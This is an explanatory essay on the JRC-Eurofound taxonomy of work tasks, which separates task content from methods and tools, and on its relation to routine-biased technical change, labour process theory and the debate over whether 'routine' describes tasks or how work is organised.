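# Classifying Work Tasks by Content and Method: The Fernández-Macías Taxonomy and Its Use in Labour Economics

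## Why do labour economists study tasks?

The JRC-Eurofound taxonomy classifies the activities people carry out at work. It describes any job by what the worker does (physical, intellectual and social tasks), how employers organise the work (how much autonomy, teamwork and routine) and which tools the worker uses. Enrique Fernández-Macías, Martina Bisello and colleagues developed it at Eurofound, an EU agency in Dublin that studies living and working conditions, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They published a first version in 2016 and a revised one in *A Taxonomy of Tasks for Assessing the Impact of New Technologies* (2020). Researchers use it to compare European jobs and to judge which parts of them computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) could take over.

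For most of the twentieth century, labour economists paid little attention to what workers did on the job. They measured how many people firms hired, what those workers earned and how much education they had. That changed in the early 2000s, when a group of American economists tried to explain how computers were affecting the demand for labour. Sociologists had already been studying the content of work for decades, with different questions in mind, and the taxonomy borrows from both fields.

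### Tasks, skills, occupations and jobs

Labour economists define a task as any unit of work activity that produces output. A sales assistant in a shoe shop, for example, finds the right size in the stockroom, takes payment and calms angry customers. A skill is a person's ability to perform a task, so an assistant who knows how to calm customers has that skill even on days when nobody complains. An occupation, such as "shop sales assistant", is a group of jobs with similar tasks. Statisticians in Europe code occupations with the international classification ISCO. In this literature, "job" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech and refers to one occupation in one economic sector, so sales workers in retail have a different job from sales workers at a telephone company.

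Rodrigues, Fernández-Macías and Sostero (2021), in *A unified conceptual framework of tasks, skills and competences*, put skills on the supply side of the labour market and tasks on the demand side, because workers bring abilities and employers bundle activities into jobs. Either can change without the other. If a shoe shop installs a self-service till, the assistant can still take payments, but the job no longer requires it. Rodrigues and colleagues add that the size of a task is arbitrary. Fastening a screw and factory assembly as a whole are both tasks, and researchers choose the level that suits their question.

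### Why one scale of skill was not enough

The older theory was skill-biased technical change, the idea that new technology raises the demand for educated workers relative to everyone else. It ranks workers on a single scale from low to high skill. If technology favours more skilled workers, employment should grow fastest at the top of the scale, more slowly in the middle and slowest at the bottom.

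In several rich countries, high-skilled and low-skilled jobs both grew while those in between declined, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Fernández-Macías and Bisello's *Measuring the Content and Methods of Work* lists the United States and Germany in the 1990s, Britain since the 1970s, and Canada in the 1980s and 1990s as examples. A theory in which demand simply rises with skill cannot explain this pattern, because low-skilled jobs did better than middle-skilled ones.

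Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, criticised the older theory for a different reason. They argued that it named the link between computers and the demand for graduates without explaining why the link existed. To find out what computers do, they looked at work from what they called a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks, and asked which of them a computer could perform.

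Autor and colleagues drew two distinctions between tasks. A task is routine, in their sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine otherwise. (Fernández-Macías and colleagues dispute this use of "routine".) A task is also either cognitive, if it deals with information, or manual. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, while moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine and manual, and computers or computer-controlled machines can replace people in both. Solving new problems, persuading and managing are non-routine cognitive tasks. Computers make the people who do them more productive, as when a lawyer can search a whole library of cases in minutes. Autor and colleagues expected computers to do little to replace or help people in non-routine manual tasks, of which the standard example was driving through city traffic.

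Autor and colleagues' distinction between routine and non-routine tasks rests largely on an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, which they quote: "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can read scrawled handwriting, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing it, so nobody could program a computer to do it. Autor and colleagues specified that this limit applied to the computers of the time, but many later readers treated non-routine tasks as "safe harbours" for human workers, in the phrase of *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026). That has since become a poor assumption, because software can now learn tasks such as reading handwriting from examples, without anyone spelling out the rules.

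The theory is about tasks, so a machine does not have to do everything a worker does. Autor and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although it cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

### What happens when computers get cheaper

Autor and colleagues put the idea into a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of an economy to its output:

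Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital, meaning the work that computers do. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of income that goes to non-routine tasks. L_R and C are added together because the model's main assumption is that a unit of computer capital does exactly the same work as a unit of routine labour. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracketed term, so each unit of it is worth more when more routine work is done, whether by people or computers.

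The falling price of a unit of computer capital, ρ (rho), drives the model. An employer who can buy routine work from a computer at ρ will not pay a person more than ρ for the same amount, so the routine wage w_R equals ρ. Employers buy routine input until the value of one more unit equals its price. If θ (theta) is the ratio of routine to non-routine input, (L_R + C)/L_N, this condition is ρ = (1−β)θ^(−β), and the non-routine wage is w_N = βθ^(1−β). A 1 per cent fall in ρ raises θ by about 1/β per cent.

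Workers differ in how good they are at routine and non-routine work, and each chooses whichever pays better. An invented economy of 100 people, with β set to 0.5, shows the effect. Sixty people can each supply either 1 unit of non-routine work or half a unit of routine work. The other forty can each supply 1 unit of routine work. Twenty of them could instead supply half a unit of non-routine work, and the other twenty only a fifth of a unit. Now the price of computer capital halves.

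| | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine wage, per unit | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Non-routine wage, per unit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Routine labour (L_R) | 40 | 20 |
| Computer capital (C) | 20 | 260 |
| Non-routine labour (L_N) | 60 | 70 |
| Output (Q) | 60 | 140 |

At the higher price, both kinds of work pay 0.50 a unit, and forty people do routine work because they produce more there. At the lower price, twenty of them can earn 0.25 by staying or 0.50 by supplying half a unit of non-routine work, so they switch, and routine labour halves. Employers now use 280 units of routine input, up from 60, and computers supply nearly all of it. The sixty non-routine specialists earn twice as much as before, the twenty who switched earn the same, and the twenty who stayed earn half as much.

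Autor and colleagues chose perfect substitution between computers and routine workers to keep the algebra simple. They need to assume only that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour. A bigger limit is that their formula omits non-routine manual work. The model can explain a rising demand for graduates, which was their aim, but because of this omission it cannot by itself explain growth at the bottom of the wage scale.

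To test the theory, they combined employment data for 1960 to 1998 with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government handbook in which examiners rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. From 1970 to 1998, average routine cognitive input fell by 8.7 points, on a scale that ranks jobs by their percentile in the 1960 distribution, while non-routine interactive input rose by 11.5 points. Industries with more routine work in 1960 had adopted more computers by 1997. This relation is clear, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Task shifts could explain 60 per cent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

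The weak point is the ratings, which government examiners had not designed for this purpose. For instance, a score for finger dexterity had to represent routine manual work, although surgeons also need dexterity.

### The cheapest capable factor gets the task

A firm may not use a machine for a task even if the machine can do it. Under the principle economists call comparative advantage, a task goes to whichever capable worker or machine can do it at the lowest economic cost. This cost includes what the worker or machine could earn elsewhere. The sixty specialists in the invented economy above could all do routine work, but their time is worth more in other tasks. Around 2010, the carmaker Nissan relied heavily on robots in Japan but used far fewer in India. The robots were just as capable in India, but labour there was much cheaper.

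In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built this rule into a model that does yield polarisation. They ranked tasks from simple to complex and assigned the simple ones to low-skilled workers, the complex ones to high-skilled workers and the rest to middle-skilled workers. Then they let machines become cheaper than people at some of the middle tasks, such as clerical work and machine operation, which are often routine. The displaced workers move to simpler or more complex tasks, at which they are less productive. Employment shrinks in the middle and grows at both ends, and middle-skilled workers' wages are likely to suffer.

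*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) describes the task approach as the dominant framework for analysing technology and labour. Studies of AI's effect on employment still commonly start from it.

### Tasks as a means of control

The taxonomy's other source is labour process theory, which goes back to Karl Marx. The American Marxist Harry Braverman gave the theory its modern form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), published when computers were still rare in most workplaces. Economists take tasks as given and ask who or what will perform them, whereas Braverman asked how work came to be divided into tasks and attributed this largely to managers' wish to control the work.

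Unlike a machine, a person at work can slow down, improvise or refuse, so an employer has to secure cooperation as well as hours, whether by coercion or by consent. A craft worker who alone understands how to make the product is hard to direct and hard to replace. Managers can avoid depending on such workers by studying the craft, breaking it into small steps, specifying how to do each one and assigning the steps to different people. The best-known programme of this kind was Taylorism, named after the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Rodrigues and colleagues, citing Braverman, describe its aims as tighter managerial control, lower wages and greater efficiency.

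Cetrulo, Guarascio and Virgillito (2019), in *Anatomy of the Italian occupational structure*, summarise Braverman's view as a transfer of workers' knowledge into machines, coordinated by a growing layer of management. They also draw on the economist Richard Edwards, who described how the means of control changed over time, from the owner's direct orders in small firms to the pace of the machinery and then to bureaucratic rules.

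Autor and colleagues count a task as routine once somebody knows the rules for it, and Braverman fills a gap in their model by explaining where many of those rules came from. By the time computers became cheap, managers had often spent decades making the work regular enough for a machine. Autor and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote on manual work, where they cite Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility.

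It is hard to tell how much of this was control and how much was efficiency, since a well-drilled assembly line provides both. Cetrulo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that power matters. They analysed 25 questions from an Italian survey of 16,000 workers in 797 occupations to find the underlying factors on which occupations differ. The factor that combined attributes of power, such as authority over how others work, explained more of the variation than any other, and it was distinct from the factors for knowledge. The result depends on the choice of questions, about half of which concerned how work is organised rather than what workers know or produce. Still, it suggests that a description of jobs without hierarchy leaves out a large part of how they differ.

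### Four faults in the economists' approach

In *A comprehensive European database of tasks indices for socio-economic research* (2021), Bisello, Fana and colleagues credit the economists with a better understanding of recent labour markets but identify four faults in their work. They list the same faults in *What workers do and how* (2023), and their taxonomy is an attempt to avoid them.

Bisello and colleagues argue that the economists ignored older research on the division of labour and the organisation of work. Some three decades before economists began studying polarisation, Braverman had described a decline in mid-skilled working-class occupations and a growth in low-skilled service jobs. Bisello and colleagues qualify the comparison, since his explanation differed fundamentally from those in the later literature. Their criticism is a little unfair to Autor and colleagues, who cite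 several studies of workplace reorganisation and say that they set the subject aside.

Most of the research classified whole occupations instead of measuring tasks. If "bookkeeper" counts as a routine occupation, every bookkeeper counts as routine, even if their tasks differ or change over time. The best evidence that this matters comes from Autor and colleagues, who compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the handbook they used. They found that tasks had changed within occupations whose titles stayed the same, and that these changes made up almost half of the effect they found on the demand for graduates. A study that gives each occupation one fixed label would miss them. Bisello and colleagues acknowledge that newer data have eased the problem.

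Economists also tended to pick out a few types of task, usually routine, manual and cognitive, and to treat each separately. But jobs are bundles of tasks that belong together, and a change to one task affects the others. If a self-service till takes over the payments in the shoe shop, somebody still has to find the sizes and deal with complaints, so the shop may need the same assistant to do different work. The 2003 model leaves out this mixture, because although its workers can split their time between routine and non-routine tasks, each ends up doing only one kind.

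The last fault concerns comparative advantage. If relative cost alone decides whether a person or a machine does a task, then technology and prices determine the outcome, and the values and social relations of a particular time and place play no part. Unions, minimum wages and welfare states do enter the model, but only through their effect on labour costs. This does not explain supervisors, whose tasks exist largely because other workers have to be persuaded or made to cooperate. Fernández-Macías and Bisello argue that production does not need supervisors in a purely technical sense. Nor does cost alone settle which services a society provides. Social-democratic countries have tended to expand public social services and limit low-paid manual service work, while market-oriented economies at a similar level of development often did the opposite, so their workers perform a different mix of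 tasks.

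## How does the classification separate what is done from how it is done?

The JRC-Eurofound taxonomy describes every job by both what the worker does and how they do it. For example, two bakers may both shape loaves by hand, but the one in a village bakery decides when to start the next batch, while the one in a large plant follows a written recipe and a supervisor's timetable. Their work is nearly the same in content but very different in method.

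Bisello and colleagues describe how Fernández-Macías and Bisello built this structure in two steps. They first listed the kinds of task other researchers had discussed. The list included the cognitive and routine tasks studied in research on technology, as well as social interaction, which mattered to trade economists because work that needs personal contact is hard to move abroad. Eurofound (2016), which introduced the taxonomy, noted that most papers added categories to suit their own subject. Fernández-Macías and Bisello then devised a general model of work to organise the list and fill its gaps.

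### Things, information and people

In this model, all work changes a material thing, a piece of information or a social relation, and the type of task content depends on which of these it changes. A carpenter who planes a door does a physical task. A clerk who corrects an invoice does an intellectual task, even though the clerk also moves a pen. A sales assistant who persuades a customer does a social task.

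The taxonomy then divides each type by the kind of change involved and the skills that change usually requires. Lifting a sack and threading a needle both act on things, but strength and dexterity are separate entries because one task requires muscle and the other precise finger movements.

The object of the work does not always match the industry. Cleaning is a service, but cleaners change the physical surroundings, so their work is mainly physical. Legal services mostly involve processing information.

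The 2020 version of the taxonomy also appeared in the journal *Social Indicators Research*, as Fernández-Macías and Bisello's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Tasks for Assessing the Impact of New Technologies* (2021). The full list follows, with short explanations based mostly on those of Bisello and colleagues.

- Task content (what people do)
  - Physical tasks: handling and changing material things
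    - Strength: lifting people or heavy loads
    - Dexterity: precise movements of the hands or fingers
    - Navigation: moving oneself or objects through changing or unstructured spaces
  - Intellectual tasks: working on information and solving problems
    - Information processing
      - Uncodified information: making sense of sights and sounds
      - Codified information
        - Literacy
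          - Business: reading or writing letters, memos and invoices
          - Technical: reading or writing manuals, instructions, reports and forms
          - Humanities: reading or writing articles and books
        - Numeracy
          - Accounting: calculating prices and fractions, using a calculator
          - Analytic: preparing charts, using formulas or advanced mathematics
    - Problem solving
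      - Information gathering and evaluation
        - Search and retrieval: finding the information a problem calls for
        - Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: grasping new or general ideas
      - Creativity and resolution
        - Creativity: coming up with new solutions
        - Planning and implementation: working out the steps and taking them
  - Social tasks: dealing with other people as the main aim
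    - Serving and attending: responding directly to the public or customers
    - Teaching, training and coaching: passing on knowledge
    - Selling and influencing: getting others to do or buy something, negotiating
    - Managing and coordinating: coordinating or supervising colleagues
    - Caring: providing for the welfare of others
- Methods and tools (how people do it)
  - Methods: how the work is organised
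    - Autonomy
      - Latitude: freedom to decide working time, task order, methods and speed
      - Control (in reverse): direct control by a boss or clients, monitoring
    - Teamwork: working with others and coordinating with them
    - Routine
      - Repetitiveness: repeating the same procedures
      - Standardisation: following procedures and producing outputs that a formal system defines in advance
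      - Uncertainty (in reverse): having to respond to unforeseen situations
  - Tools: the technology people use
    - Non-digital machinery
    - Digital machinery
      - Autonomous: robots
      - Non-autonomous
        - Computing devices
          - Basic ICT: general office software
          - Advanced ICT: programming and system administration
          - Specialised ICT: software for a particular line of work
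        - Other digital machines

At the lowest level the list has 30 entries, 18 for content and 12 for methods and tools.

### Following one branch down

An electrician who reads the installation manual for a fuse box is doing a task at the sixth level of this list. Under task content, the task is intellectual because the electrician is working on information. It is information processing, whereas finding out why the fuse keeps blowing would be problem solving. The information is codified because somebody has put it into words, unlike the hum of a faulty switch. The task counts as literacy because the electrician is reading words rather than figures, and as technical because the text is a manual rather than a letter or a book.

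Other branches are shorter. Strength is at the third level and has nothing beneath it. Bisello and colleagues regard entries at the same level as equally general, so a researcher can compare strength with information processing or caring, but should not compare it with technical literacy.

The taxonomy's uneven depth is due in good part to the available data. Fernández-Macías and Bisello took the division between literacy and numeracy from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, whose detail let them split both further. They found no suitable breakdown of social tasks in the literature, so they drew up their own after inspecting lists of occupations and the topics their data sources covered. The taxonomy therefore separates three kinds of reading but classifies the handwork of both surgeons and fruit pickers as dexterity.

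Nesting categories is useful when a total would obscure differences between the tasks in it. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, reports that building workers do a fair amount of technical reading and problem solving, although their jobs are typically physical. A single score for intellectual work would combine these tasks with handling letters and invoices.

### Why methods and tools stand apart

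Fernández-Macías and Bisello think that different factors shape the content of tasks and the methods used to do them. Content depends mostly on the product, which in turn depends on what people want or need. If a country makes leather shoes, somebody has to cut and sew leather. Content therefore tends to vary by economic sector, with more physical tasks in farming and manufacturing and more social tasks in services. They accept that the link is loose in a modern economy, where many of a shoe company's employees do not make shoes.

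Methods and tools depend less on the product and more on technology and the social organisation of production. Fernández-Macías and Bisello call them more "historically and institutionally contingent", meaning that two societies or firms can make the same thing in very different ways. Rodrigues and colleagues also use the example of shoemaking, where a firm that makes luxury customised shoes may hire versatile workers and give them a lot of autonomy, while a firm that makes cheap standard ones may divide the work into narrow steps, as Taylor recommended. They add that industrial relations, cultural norms and personal relations affect how firms arrange the work.

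The shoemaker example also shows a weakness in the split. The luxury shoemaker may cut, sew and finish a pair, while a worker in the other firm only cuts. Cutting has the same content in both firms, but the two jobs differ in content because managers decided which tasks to combine. In practice, the taxonomy describes jobs. Fernández-Macías and Bisello say that no statistical source observes individual tasks and that "task" is an analytical tool for comparing jobs or occupations. Management can therefore change a job's content as well as its methods, so the split works better as a definition than as a causal explanation.

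Recent evidence on the causes is mixed. Jimenez Martinez, Villani and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Fernández-Macías, analysed 2022 survey responses from workers in 22 European countries. Occupation was the main systematic source of differences in tasks. Country mattered consistently more than industry, which had only a marginal role. The large national differences fit the view that institutions shape work. The weak role of industry is harder to reconcile with the idea that content depends on the sector, although occupation may already capture much of what a sector produces. Most nurses, for example, work in health care.

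Jimenez Martinez and colleagues also found that the answers formed four groups: information processing, autonomy, social tasks, and physical and routine work. Physical work is content and routine is a method, yet they came out together. That does not make them the same thing, since two features can occur in the same jobs and still have different causes. It does mean that survey data alone would not have produced the taxonomy's division. (Whether routine belongs among the methods at all is a dispute of its own.)

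The taxonomy deliberately counts even robots as tools. In the economists' approach, a machine can perform a task in the same sense as a person. Fernández-Macías and Bisello object that machines have no agency, so somebody must always design, control or maintain them. They allow for an exception if "a proper artificial intelligence" ever comes into existence. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent could be skilled at a task, but they reserve the word "task" for human work.

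Counting machines as tools makes sense when the aim is to describe people's jobs. But robots are the only autonomous tools on the list, so software that answers customers' emails by itself has no obvious place. It is autonomous, so it does not fit under computing devices, and it is not a robot in the usual sense.

### What changed between 2016 and 2020

The 2016 version had 20 entries at its lowest level, ten fewer than the revision.

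| Part of the taxonomy | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | Strength, dexterity | Navigation added |
| Information processing | Literacy, numeracy | Uncodified sights and sounds added |
| Problem solving | Gathering information; creativity and resolution | Each split into two |
| Social tasks | Serving, teaching, selling, managing | Caring added |
| Autonomy | One entry | Split into latitude and control |
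| Routine | Repetitiveness, standardisation | Uncertainty added, in reverse |
| Tools | Machines other than ICT, basic ICT, programming | Robots, specialised ICT and other digital machines added |

Bisello and colleagues explain that most of the changes address gaps that later studies found when using the first version. These gaps made it harder to analyse the effects of recent technology. For example, the 2016 list had no good place for driving, which takes little strength and depends only partly on dexterity. In the 2020 list, driving falls mainly under navigation and the processing of sights and sounds, tasks that a self-driving car must also perform.

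Fernández-Macías and Bisello wanted to include caring and entertaining in the first version of the taxonomy but could not find specific data on either. Their measure of serving captured caring only to some extent. The taxonomy still has no entry for entertaining, so an actor's main task is hard to classify. The JRC's 2021 framework may also confuse readers about caring, because Rodrigues and colleagues include it in their text but omit it from their list.

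The change to autonomy allows for workers who have one kind of freedom without another. Someone working from home may have a lot of latitude, choosing the hours and the order of tasks, but also be under close control, with software recording every keystroke. Control is scored in reverse, so monitoring lowers the autonomy score. Uncertainty is also scored in reverse, so a job with few surprises scores higher on routine.

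### Entries that fit badly

Bisello and colleagues say that the processing of sights and sounds has an ambiguous position in the taxonomy. Sights and sounds are information, so processing them is an intellectual task under the taxonomy's rule. But people mostly do it without conscious effort, and it correlates better with the physical tasks than with the intellectual ones. Bisello and colleagues kept it in the intellectual branch but left it out of the intellectual total.

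*What workers do and how* reports that the average European job scores 0.26 for sights and sounds and 0.44 for codified information, on the taxonomy's scale from 0 to 1. The average of these two scores is 0.35, but the published score for information processing as a whole is 0.44, the same as for codified information alone.

This is a reasonable compromise for most purposes, but it produces odd results in some jobs. A radiologist studying a scan and a forklift driver watching for pedestrians are both processing visual information, and neither activity adds to the intellectual total, though few people would call the radiologist's work physical. Anyone studying image-recognition software would do better to use the separate entry than the total.

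Managing is also hard to classify. Fernández-Macías and Bisello criticised Autor and colleagues for counting managerial responsibilities as cognitive work, arguing that this brings organisational power into a measure of something else. They moved managing to the social tasks, where it still counts as content. This is hard to reconcile with their view that supervisors meet a social need rather than a technical one, and *What workers do and how* describes managing and coordinating as mostly a reflection of hierarchical power.

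If that is right, managing depends on how a firm organises its workers, so by the reasoning behind the split between content and method, it should be a method. There is still a case for keeping it under content, because managers work on other people's behaviour, which is an object of work like any other, and a large project needs some coordination even if nobody resists. However, the definition of managing combines coordinating with supervising, so one score covers both drawing up the rota and disciplining latecomers.

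### A nurse on two wards

A hospital nurse is a useful test case because the job involves nearly everything on the list. Fernández-Macías and Bisello found that nurses and doctors score high on both physical and intellectual tasks, contrary to the common assumption that a job with more of one has less of the other. The nurse below is invented, and the amounts are rough judgements rather than measured scores.

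| Content entry | What the nurse does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Helps patients turn over and stand up | Medium |
| Dexterity | Dresses wounds, gives injections | High |
| Navigation | Pushes beds through busy corridors | Medium |
| Sights and sounds | Notices a change in skin colour or breathing | High |
| Business literacy | Exchanges messages with other departments | Medium |
| Technical literacy | Reads instructions, fills in patient records | High |
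| Humanities literacy | Reads an occasional journal article | Low |
| Accounting numeracy | Works out doses | Medium |
| Analytic numeracy | Prepares a chart now and then | Low |
| Search and retrieval | Looks up a drug's side effects | Medium |
| Conceptualisation and learning | Learns a new procedure | Medium |
| Creativity | Finds a way to calm a confused patient | Medium |
| Planning | Decides whom to see first | High |
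| Serving | Answers call bells | High |
| Teaching | Shows a patient how to inject insulin | Medium |
| Selling and influencing | Persuades a patient to get out of bed | Medium |
| Managing | Directs a healthcare assistant | Low |
| Caring | Washes, feeds and reassures patients | High |

Lifting a patient counts as strength, even though the patient is a person, because the nurse is moving a weight. Reassuring the same patient counts as caring.

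Now suppose the hospital introduces a strict protocol system. The patients have the same illnesses and need the same treatment, but the electronic records in which the nurse writes notes now also contain instructions to follow. *New technologies and related changes at work as triggers for professional development*, an interview study of nursing, mentions both electronic documentation and patient lifts, which the nurse in this example uses.

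| Method or tool | Before the protocol | Under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Chooses the order and pace of tasks | The system sets the order and the times |
| Control | A senior nurse looks in now and then | The system logs each step and flags delays |
| Teamwork | Works closely with colleagues | The same |
| Repetitiveness | Adapts familiar procedures to each patient | Repeats each procedure in the same way |
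| Standardisation | Follows general guidelines | Follows written steps and records set outcomes |
| Uncertainty | Often meets unforeseen situations | Still meets them, with instructions for some |
| Non-digital machinery | Hand-operated patient lift | The same |
| Robots | None | None |
| Basic ICT | Email | The same |
| Advanced ICT | None | None |
| Specialised ICT | Electronic patient records | The same records, with instructions |
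| Other digital machines | Infusion pump | The same |

The nurse's work becomes less autonomous and more routine, while most of its content stays the same. Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Work in the Digital Era* that people in similar jobs within one occupation can do them very differently.

Research on care work gives the example some support. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, a study of older people's care in four Swedish municipalities, draws on earlier work suggesting that such technology can make care more standardised, divide it into segments and make workers' performance more visible to managers. It also cautions that care is more than a set of standardised tasks, because good carers notice what a particular person needs. On the protocol ward, the nurse has to notice without instructions that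 a patient has gone unusually quiet.

Two content entries do change slightly. The nurse fills in more forms, which raises technical literacy, and no longer decides whom to see first, which lowers planning. The drop in planning points to an overlap in the taxonomy, because deciding the order of one's tasks counts as latitude under method and also looks like planning under content. If a survey showed nurses planning less, researchers could not tell from that score alone whether patients' needs had changed or managers had taken over the decisions.

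### From tasks to skills and competences

Schools and training programmes need to know what people should be able to do, which a list of tasks does not directly show. Rodrigues and colleagues pair each task with a skill, which turns the content half of the taxonomy into a classification of physical, intellectual and social skills.

The methods and tools half of the taxonomy has no clear equivalent among skills, because there is no separate skill of working under a strict protocol or on a computer in general. Rodrigues and colleagues break the demands of each tool or method down into content skills. They treat computer use as requiring information processing, problem solving and the dexterity to type, and teamwork as requiring social skills.

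Whether tasks and skills match one-to-one depends partly on how a skill is defined. Fernández-Macías and Bisello had written earlier that the match is not necessarily one-to-one and can change over time, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues call it strictly one-to-one. If a skill means the ability to do a given task, each skill matches exactly one task. In practice, people carry abilities from one task to another, so the framework describes skills as more or less transferable. It also ranks them by complexity. Multiplying is a simpler skill than raising a number to a power, because a person has to master multiplication first.

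Employers hire people for jobs, so the framework also groups tasks into domains. A domain can be any cluster of tasks, and a job is a fairly consistent cluster attached to a position in an organisation. Competence is a general ability to do well in a domain. It requires skills, knowledge (an understanding of the domain's facts and ideas) and attitudes, such as attention to detail. Whether a trait is an attitude or a skill can depend on the work. Rodrigues and colleagues count empathy as a skill in psychological care but as at most a desirable attitude in statistical analysis.

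They express a person's competence in a domain as a formula:

C = g(E) · S^α · K^β · A^γ

S, K and A stand for skills, knowledge and attitudes, and the exponents α, β and γ set how much each one matters in that domain. E is expertise, which people gain mainly through experience and which helps them make better use of the other three. Because the terms multiply, a balanced mix gives higher competence than a lopsided one with the same total. If each exponent is one third and g(E) is 1, a nurse with 0.6 on all three has a competence of 0.6. A nurse with 0.9 for skills, 0.8 for knowledge and 0.1 for attitudes has a competence of about 0.42. Rodrigues and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and do not estimate the exponents from data.

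The distinction between skill and competence matters on the protocol ward. The nurse there needs nearly all the same skills as before because the tasks have barely changed. But knowledge helps people handle unfamiliar situations, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that abilities may decline when rarely used. After some years of following instructions, the nurse may still dress a wound perfectly but be less prepared for a patient whose symptoms the protocol does not cover.

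## Is routine a kind of task or a way of organising work?

Under the taxonomy, which counts routine as a method of work, the nurse's work on the protocol ward became more routine while its content hardly changed. Economists who follow Autor, Levy and Murnane would say that working out doses was routine long before the hospital introduced the protocol, because any computer can apply the formula. They would still call dressing a wound non-routine, however closely the nurse keeps to the written steps, because no machine could do it by following programmed rules.

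The word "routine" therefore refers to two different properties of work. The economists use it for tasks that a machine could do by following rules, while in the taxonomy it describes work that a person does in a repetitive, regulated and predictable way. The two properties often occur together, so it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about the other.

### Competing definitions

Fernández-Macías and Bisello quote the 2003 article as defining routine tasks by their "methodical repetition of an unwavering procedure". In the article, Autor and colleagues use the phrase about a few manual tasks, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, to explain why engineers can program them. Repetition is a sign that a task is routine, but the test is whether a machine can do it by following rules. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor left repetition out of their definition and called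 a task routine if people understand it well enough to write it down in full as "a series of instructions to be executed by a machine".

The taxonomy defines routine without reference to machines. A job's routine score is the average of its scores for repetitiveness, standardisation and lack of uncertainty, and these come mostly from workers' answers to survey questions. For repetitiveness, Bisello and colleagues used questions on repetitive hand or arm movements, tasks lasting less than one minute or less than ten minutes, and monotonous work. For standardisation, they used questions on whether production or performance targets set the pace and whether the job involves precise quality standards.

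The question about monotony is an odd choice because the answers partly reflect boredom. Fernández-Macías and Bisello had criticised the economists' term "routine" in part because it means boring in everyday speech, and work can be boring without being repetitive or easy to codify.

The measure of uncertainty is narrow because it uses a single question about how often workers have to interrupt one task to take on another they did not foresee. Driving through city traffic was economists' standard example of a non-routine task, yet drivers and mobile plant operators score 0.76 for lack of uncertainty, against an average of 0.56. Presumably few drivers have to stop driving to do another task, however unpredictable the traffic is.

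Bisello and colleagues report that in 2014 Britta Matthes and colleagues used a German panel survey to measure routine through its opposites, complexity and autonomy. Complexity covered reacting to unforeseen situations, learning new things and dealing with problems. Autonomy meant the freedom to set goals and organise one's own work. On this definition, routine work is simple or closely directed. In the taxonomy, learning and problem solving belong to content, and autonomy is a method separate from routine.

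The choice changes which workers count as routine. A farmer, for example, may be free to decide when to milk the cows but still have to milk them every day. Skilled agricultural workers who produce for the market score 0.71 for autonomy, well above the average of 0.53, so they are far from routine on that half of the German definition. But they score above average on all three of the taxonomy's components.

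### The argument for calling routine a method

Fernández-Macías and Bisello start from the point that people can do the same kind of work with more or less routine. *Job tasks in the EU* (Sostero, 2025) compares a cook in a French fine-dining restaurant with one in an American fast-food chain. The two may belong to the same occupation, but the fast-food cook works in a more repetitive and standardised way. As Sostero points out, they also prepare different meals, so the example does not isolate the difference in routine.

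Taylorism deliberately made factory work routine, although the materials, such as metal and leather, did not require it. Fernández-Macías and Bisello conclude that how routine a task is depends on how an employer organises it, not on the material nature of the work, so routine belongs with autonomy and teamwork as a way of organising work.

Some evidence on present-day jobs supports the view that routine is a way of organising work. Bisello and colleagues report from earlier comparisons that the content of an occupation differs much less between countries than its methods and tools do. Sostero found that women report about 5 per cent more routine than men after adjusting for occupation. The gap is small, and men and women in the same occupation may do slightly different tasks, but it is hard to explain if occupation alone determines the level of routine.

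The history, however, shows only that managers can add routine to some tasks, not that they can add as much to calming an angry customer as to cutting leather. A rough check is whether routine varies independently of content. If employers could organise any content in any way, a job's scores for physical and intellectual tasks would be poor predictors of its score for routine. Bisello and colleagues published the correlations between these scores across European jobs, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

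| Component of routine | Physical tasks | Intellectual tasks | Non-digital machinery | Computing devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | 0.69 | −0.79 | 0.62 | −0.75 |
| Standardisation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.37 | Close to 0 |
| Lack of uncertainty | 0.33 | −0.43 | 0.28 | −0.41 |

Standardisation fits the taxonomy's concept of a method, because it is almost unrelated to whether a job is physical or intellectual. Repetitiveness does not fit, because it is much higher in physical jobs and much lower in intellectual ones, so a job's content is a good guide to how repetitive it is.

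There are two ways to defend the view that routine is a way of organising work. Managers may have chosen to divide manual work more finely than office work, in which case the correlation between repetitiveness and physical tasks reflects their choices and not the limits of the material. Several of the survey questions are also about movements or motions, which raises the correlation. Both explanations are plausible, but correlations between jobs cannot show whether they are correct. The case for routine as a method is still much stronger for standardisation than for repetitiveness.

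### Does routine just mean undemanding?

Fernández-Macías and Bisello also object that the economists' two main categories overlap. They argue that, almost by definition, a routine task takes little cognitive effort and a non-routine task takes more. If so, "routine" and "cognitive" are nearly opposite ends of one scale, and a researcher who treats them as separate dimensions is measuring much the same thing twice.

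This complaint is a little unfair to the 2003 article, whose cognitive tasks include bookkeeping, which deals with information but need not take much thought. It applies better to a later scheme that many economists adopted, which has only three categories: abstract, routine and manual. Its abstract tasks are the intellectually demanding ones, so an occupation with a lot of routine work will tend to have little abstract work.

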